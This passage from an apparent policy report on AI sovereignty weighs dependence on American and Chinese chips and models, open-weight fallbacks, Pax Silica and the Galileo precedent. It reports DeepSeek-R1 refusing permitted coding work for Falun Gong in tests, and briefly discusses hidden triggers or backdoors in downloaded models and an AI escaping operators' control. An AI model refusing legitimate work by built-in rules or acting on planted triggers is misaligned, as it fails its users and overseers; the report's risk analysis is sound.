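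Annett, Hanson and Giordano (2025) are more worried about deliberate tampering. Their opinion piece, *Major Concerns About Microelectronics*, cites undocumented communication devices found in Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the power grid, and describes them as a latent kill switch. The devices could be used that way, but finding them does not establish why they were there. Annett and colleagues want the United States to ban offshore production of critical chips for military systems and to limit foreign sourcing to close defence partners that accept inspections.

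An audit that only counts Chinese parts measures the risk of a supply cutoff better than the risk of compromise. To find compromise, auditors would do better to start with parts that can receive outside signals and control something important, wherever they were made.

### The open-weight trade-off

A buyer that downloads an open-weight model gains protection from surveillance and from being denied access to that version, but accepts a risk that the model is compromised. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open-weight models give a government more control than closed ones do. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets others run it on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

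*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, warns that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. This does not apply to a downloaded copy of the model on an isolated network. CAISI tested downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so its results do not apply to the app.

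Downloading a model does not rule out every kind of denial, because a developer can in effect build refusal to serve particular customers into the file. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the answer. The researchers ran the model themselves, so the refusals came from its parameters and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers.

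Compromise can also do more harm than denial. A ministry that loses its model is left with nothing at worst, while one with a compromised model may act on false intelligence. Let *C* be the value of a sound model, *D* the damage from a compromised one and *h* the chance that the model is compromised. Using the model is better than having none if

(1 − *h*)*C* > *hD*, or equivalently *h* < *C* / (*C* + *D*).

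If *C* is 60 and *D* is 200, the ministry can accept a risk of up to 23%. If *D* is 600, the limit is 9%. Nobody can measure *h* precisely, but a ministry has a good deal of control over *D*. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure, even without a frontier model of its own. A model that summarises documents on an isolated network, with people checking its work, can do much less damage than one that writes software for weapons. Even on an isolated network, an enemy could put a trigger in a document that it expects the model to read.

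In one respect, a downloaded model from a rival is easier to check than a hosted model from an ally. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer can also change a hosted model after it has been tested. A downloaded file stays the same, and the buyer can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that it is the file testers examined. A government with close ties to an American developer could ask for similar access, but an ordinary customer can't.

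Relying on Chinese models also carries a political risk. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models are a more politically exposed hedge than people commonly assume. In August 2026, an article in Just Security called on the United States to take direct action to degrade China's AI developers. An ally that depended on those developers' models could come under pressure to stop using them. Keeping a Chinese model only as a fallback limits both problems. The ministry can test the file in advance and is exposed to a hidden behaviour only if a cut-off forces it to use the model.

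## National self-sufficiency, allied pooling and cooperation between rivals

A ministry that keeps a tested open-weight model in reserve is better protected against a cut-off, but it still needs foreign chips to run the model. Governments have tried to reduce this wider dependence by building more at home and arranging supplies with allies. Some American officials want to manage the rivalry with China by keeping China dependent on American chips.

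### What national programmes have built

Sovereign AI is AI capability that a state controls at one or more layers, such as chips, models or data centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Its first Sovereign AI Index, in April 2026, covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by one of its compilers. The August update covered 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

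Many of the projects rely on American companies. The updated index, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, finds that more than three-fifths of national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and that four-fifths of these involve an American one. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, budgeted at $3.54 billion, runs on Nvidia chips in a cloud that the American company Oracle operates.

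The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, but this is weak evidence of independence because such projects can still depend on foreign chips. For example, the index lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a large language model that a group led by SK Telecom built for the South Korean government's programme, but the group trained it on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips.

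A.X K1 also shows that training a large model below the frontier has become cheap. The main training run took about 73 days and used roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At a guessed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost between $4 million and $7 million, though staff, data and failed experiments would add a good deal.

About 40% of the model projects in the index now train from scratch instead of adapting an existing model. CNAS finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's size. They can still be good enough for particular jobs, such as translating confidential documents, of which armed forces have many. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, for this purpose, and it translated the documents better than one of Meta's models.

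The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, while most other countries have disclosed no more than a few hundred million dollars. These totals include money that governments have announced but not yet spent.

### Which layers are within reach

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier training programme in 2026 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A training cluster of 100,000 processors costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

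The hardware and energy cost of a leading training run has also risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. If a run costs $300 million in 2026 and the trend holds, a leading run in 2028 will cost about $3.7 billion. But better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so by 2028 a country could reproduce the 2026 model for about $40 million, even without cheaper chips. On these assumptions, matching a two-year-old leading model costs about a hundredth as much as training a new one.

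This explains why so many governments settle for models below the frontier. Whether that is wise depends on the task. A two-year-old translation model is still useful, but a cyber model of the same age may find few of the weaknesses an attacker's newer model can exploit.

The table uses Woodward and Rogoyski's rough costs to show what a middle-sized state could control.

| Capability | Rough cost | What still comes from abroad |
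|---|---|---|
| Laws and audits governing data and deployed systems | Modest | Often the systems themselves |
| Staff and facilities to test models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Access to closed models |
| An open-weight model adapted to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Usually the original model |
| Data centres that run models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Chips and most models |
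| A cluster for frontier training | $3–5 billion, plus each training programme | Chips and much of the expertise |

Self-sufficiency is even harder to achieve in chip manufacturing. Japan is supporting Rapidus, a company that plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027 and has estimated that it needs about ¥5 trillion (more than $30 billion). Rapidus uses technology from the American company IBM and an EUV machine from ASML, so Japan would still rely on foreign suppliers even if the project succeeded.

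A middle-sized state can therefore control how it uses AI and keep a fallback running on chips it already owns, but it cannot secure its own supply of new chips or frontier models. CNAS concludes that no country, including the United States, can control every input to frontier AI.

### Sovereignty from an American vendor

American companies have begun to sell AI products that promise sovereignty. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined those offered by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief, and concluded that they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies. Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion a year, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI.

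The cloud products differ in which harms they prevent. In the simplest, the American company still runs the cloud but keeps the data in the customer's country and lets the customer hold the encryption keys. This makes surveillance harder but does little to prevent a cut-off. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services in court, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that American law still applies to them. The June 2026 order showed that a lawsuit is too slow to prevent a cut-off.

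In a second arrangement, a local company operates the cloud with American technology. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defence company Thales, runs on Google's software. This arrangement is meant to keep data out of reach of American legal demands, but the operator presumably still needs Google's updates. A cloud on the customer's own premises with no connection to the vendor's network gives the strongest protection. Intelligence agencies use such systems, and the US government could not easily order one switched off, although its software would become outdated without updates.

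A sovereign cloud also can't guarantee continued access to the model that runs on it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June, customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. A ministry should therefore ask a vendor which models would keep working after an export order, and for how long.

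The Trump administration presents American technology as a route to sovereignty. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told governments in February 2026 that they could have AI "under your control" by buying the best of the American stack while their own companies caught up. Four months later, the administration had Anthropic's models withdrawn from all of those governments.

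### Allied controls on chipmaking machines

Allies have cooperated most effectively on AI so far by denying China chipmaking machines. The Dutch government began blocking ASML's sales of EUV machines there in 2019. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States to restrict other advanced equipment. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same for some older lithography machines in September and added more models a year later.

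The three governments never published the understanding, and each acts under its own law. None of them promised the others chips, machines or minerals in return. The allies also took on a risk. Three days after the Dutch government published its new rules, China announced controls on gallium and germanium that affected European and Japanese buyers as well as American ones.

Having similar export controls gave the Netherlands and Japan some protection from American rules. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted countries that already had similar controls, including these two. Dutch consent also matters because no American company can replace ASML. The Netherlands could respond to an American cut-off by threatening to withhold ASML's EUV machines from American factories, but that would be an extreme step for a small ally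 that depends on the United States for its defence. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy also weakens its bargaining power.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a broader American-led grouping that covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and models. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

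The Pax Silica declaration commits its signatories to very little. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the full text, in which they "encourage" partnerships, "intend" to cooperate more closely and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology. The text sets no quantities or deadlines, and it provides for no shared stocks and no procedure for when one member cuts off another.

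Membership of Pax Silica did not stop the United States, its strongest member, from restricting other members' access to AI models and chips in 2026. Britain, Japan and South Korea, all founding signatories, lost access to Anthropic's models in June. The European Union joined on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), while Fable 5 was still offline. In November the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, another founding signatory, unless the buyer was American.

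Singapore had just signed a second Pax Silica document, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Netherlands, which has the group's most obvious chokepoint, is not among them. The declaration aims to stop unauthorised technology transfers. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily calls the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

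Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges the criticism that the group is non-binding and centred on the United States, but defends it as the best-placed grouping available. The group may yet lead to useful mines and factories, which would reduce dependence on China. But it is unlikely to solve the separate problem of dependence on the United States, which leads the group, unless the United States agrees to limits.

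### What a binding agreement could contain

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate such limits, alone or together. They propose published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. They would also attach continuity guarantees to the packages of chips, cloud services and models that the United States promotes abroad. In June, consultation would have let British agencies prepare for the loss of access, even if it had not changed the decision.

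The 1974 agreement that created the International Energy Agency requires members to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and a member that loses more than 7% of its normal supply can ask the others to share theirs. A similar agreement for chips might require members to keep spare accelerators and packaging capacity, and to divide new production by an agreed formula in a crisis.

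Chips would be harder to share than oil, because a stock of accelerators loses value within a few years and the United States would want every chip for itself in a war over Taiwan. An ally that already holds its own stock of chips, and model files it is licensed to run, has less need to trust its supplier in a crisis. Clayton and colleagues' model suggests that the United States could also gain from such limits on its leverage, because customers who feel safe have less reason to leave.

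### Shared computing in Europe

European countries have made firmer commitments to one another. The European Union and national governments jointly fund supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC and divide the computing time by rules set in advance. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million and opened in September 2025. No single member can easily shut the others out. But JUPITER runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so the arrangement does not protect Europe if the United States refuses to sell the next generation.

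Europe's shared model projects are small. OpenEuroLLM, which brings together about twenty universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for European languages, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, a fraction of what one frontier training programme costs.

The European Union's larger plan is to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each, or 400,000 to 500,000 in total. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Colossus 2, a single data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI business, already has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

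Still, pooling gives small countries what few of them could afford alone. It can work outside Europe too. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates financed a supercomputer in India, though the machine still depends on American chips. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, takes the two countries' experience as a sign that most states can't achieve complete sovereignty but need not depend entirely on the United States or China.

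### What Galileo cost and what it bought

Satellite navigation is the best example of allies building their own version of an American system. European transport ministers approved Galileo, Europe's answer to GPS, in March 2002, a few months after the Pentagon urged them not to. The ministers expected Galileo to be working by 2008, with private companies paying much of the cost. The companies pulled out in 2007, and the European Union took over the funding.

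| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2000 | The United States stops degrading the civilian GPS signal |
| March 2002 | European ministers approve Galileo |
| June 2004 | The European Union and the United States agree to make the two systems compatible |
| 2007–2013 | The European Union budgets about €3.4 billion |
| 2014–2020 | It budgets about €7 billion more |
| December 2016 | Galileo begins its first services |

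Europe spent more than fourteen years and about €10 billion to get a partly finished satellite navigation system of its own, even though the United States never cut off its access to GPS. That sum includes EGNOS, a smaller system that improves GPS accuracy over Europe.

Europe's spending on Galileo did buy real security. The 2004 agreement with the United States lets each side jam the other's open signals in a war zone without losing its own military ones. Europe could hardly have won that concession without a system to bargain with. Most phones now use both Galileo and GPS. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, they fell back on GPS, and they could fall back on Galileo if GPS failed.

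Europe still depended on others after it built Galileo. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it lost access to the Russian rockets that had launched many of Galileo's satellites, and in 2024 it paid SpaceX to launch four. Pooling also created a new dependence inside Europe. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted service for governments and armed forces by leaving the European Union.

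The comparison between satellite navigation and AI fails in several ways, most of which make independence harder to achieve in AI. A navigation system that was good enough in 2016 is still useful ten years later, while a model that took fourteen years to build would be obsolete long before it was finished. Europe could make most of its satellites at home, but it has to import AI chips. A phone gets a more accurate position by combining GPS and Galileo signals, but a weak model usually adds little to a strong one.

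A fallback is easier to set up for AI than for GPS, because a country can download an open-weight model today and have it running within weeks. Galileo's history is therefore a better argument for funding a fallback early than for trying to match the most advanced American AI.

### Keeping China reliant on American chips

The most discussed form of cooperation between rivals is trade in chips. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long made a similar argument in milder terms. The reasoning is that if Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei has less revenue to develop better chips of its own, and the United States can later threaten to cut off supply.

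In the coercion game, these sales keep China's fallback weak. They could also make Beijing more cautious about Taiwan, since China would lose more if the factories there stopped. This aim is reasonable and fits the evidence that trade gives governments a reason to avoid war.

The main objection is that the chips also strengthen China's armed forces. An H200 has nearly seven times the processing power of an H20 by the measure in American export rules. A licence can forbid military use, but American officials can't see what a Chinese data centre is doing. A model trained by a civilian company can also end up in an army's software.

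By selling chips to China, the United States would also give China's army a lasting capability in return for leverage mainly over China's AI companies. Suppose those companies would double their stock of chips every year if they could keep buying. After one year, a cut-off would leave them with half the compute they had planned, and after two years, a quarter. An army that needs a fixed number of chips to run finished models would lose almost nothing until its chips wore out.

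Renting American chips to Chinese companies in data centres abroad would avoid part of this problem, because the United States could end their access in a day and the chips would stay outside China. Yet the American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals, while the H200 policy allows outright sales. The government has good reasons to distrust rentals, since a company can take home the model it has trained, but the two policies together make little sense as a plan to keep China dependent.

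China may also refuse to be kept reliant. The *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remark had offended Chinese leaders and helped lead their regulators to discourage companies from buying the H20. This fits Hirschman's later view that dependent countries work hard to escape their dependence. The argument for keeping China reliant was stronger before 2022, when Chinese companies bought American chips without thinking much about being cut off.

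### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Talks about AI itself have produced less cooperation than the trade in chips. American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing to this, and neither can check whether the other is keeping the commitment.

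Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026 and again at the inconclusive Shenzhen summit in November. Since May, diplomacy has mainly produced two-month extensions of the truce on minerals and blacklisted companies. These extensions are valuable to a factory that needs gallium or magnets, but they are too short to plan a new supply chain around.

The two governments could agree on some AI rules without settling their dispute over chips. They could promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems with AI, or to warn each other when an AI system escapes its operators' control. Both would gain from such rules without becoming more dependent on each other. Agreements to limit military AI or the race to AGI are harder, because each side would need to see what the other is training, which both armed forces want to hide.

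### A layered strategy

For countries that produce neither frontier models nor the chips to run them, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several imperfect protections. An organisation that needs AI for critical work should have at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and an open-weight model it can run at home. It should practise switching between them. The government should negotiate guarantees of access, invest in testing and skilled staff, and share computing with other countries where it can't afford enough alone. None of this should take money from basic cyber security.

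Choosing suppliers in different countries can greatly reduce the risk of losing both at once. If two suppliers are each unavailable 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable at once only 0.25% of the time. If the same government can stop both with one order, that figure can be as high as 5%. The second country with frontier models is China, so a Western defence ministry may have to accept two American suppliers and rely on the open-weight model as its main protection.

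That protection requires hardware as well as a copy of the model. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators. At $30,000 each, these would cost about $2 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Any defence ministry could afford one such system, but serving thousands of users at once would take many more.

Woodward and Rogoyski also advise keeping the model's file at home rather than relying on a website or cloud service for it. In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies asked the government to regulate the use of such models, not their publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. If the United States did restrict these models, it could put pressure on both an ally's American service and its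 Chinese fallback.

The strategy protects well against the sudden loss of a model, but much less well against a long interruption in chip supply, and an open-weight fallback can still contain hidden faults. Practising the switch to another model is the least expensive part of the strategy and may be the most useful. The Pentagon needed almost seven months to replace Claude with other models, and a ministry that had practised could expect to do it much faster.

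### How common are substitutes?

The economist Tera Allas thinks the debate underestimates how many alternatives there are. *AI and sovereignty* (Allas, 2026) describes four kinds. A buyer can use a similar product, as food companies could replace Madagascar's vanilla with synthetic vanillin. It can also make the same product by another method, go back to older technology, or rebuild the industry at home at great expense. Allas cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that is concentrated in a few suppliers.

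Several of the cut-offs since 2022 support this. Chinese chipmakers used older lithography machines, American buyers found antimony in Thailand, and Anthropic's customers went back to older models. In each case the substitute was slower, weaker or more expensive, but it worked.

The danger lies in the remaining quarter of concentrated trade, and AI depends on several inputs of that kind. A country that wants to make leading-edge chips efficiently has no alternative to ASML. Even where substitutes exist, they can arrive too late, as carmakers found when they lost Nexperia's chips.

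Allas accepts that substitutes differ in cost and speed, and treats sovereignty as insurance. A government should estimate how much worse off it would be after a cut-off, how likely one is and what it would cost to be better prepared. In Allas's example, Britain's F-35 fighters would slowly deteriorate if the United States withheld spare parts and software updates, although it has no switch that would ground them. Britain has accepted that risk in return for a better aircraft than it could build alone.

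A domestic capability also differs from ordinary insurance in that it can give a country skills and bargaining power even when nothing goes wrong. However, Britain's expertise in testing models was not enough to win it an exemption in June.

Allas's approach gives different answers for models, materials and chips. A second model on a ministry's own computers is cheap and quick to use, so it is worth having even if a cut-off is unlikely. Extra gallium refining costs more, but a group of allies could afford it. A national rival to TSMC would cost tens of billions of dollars and take many years to build, and most countries would get more protection by spending a small part of that money on stocks of chips.
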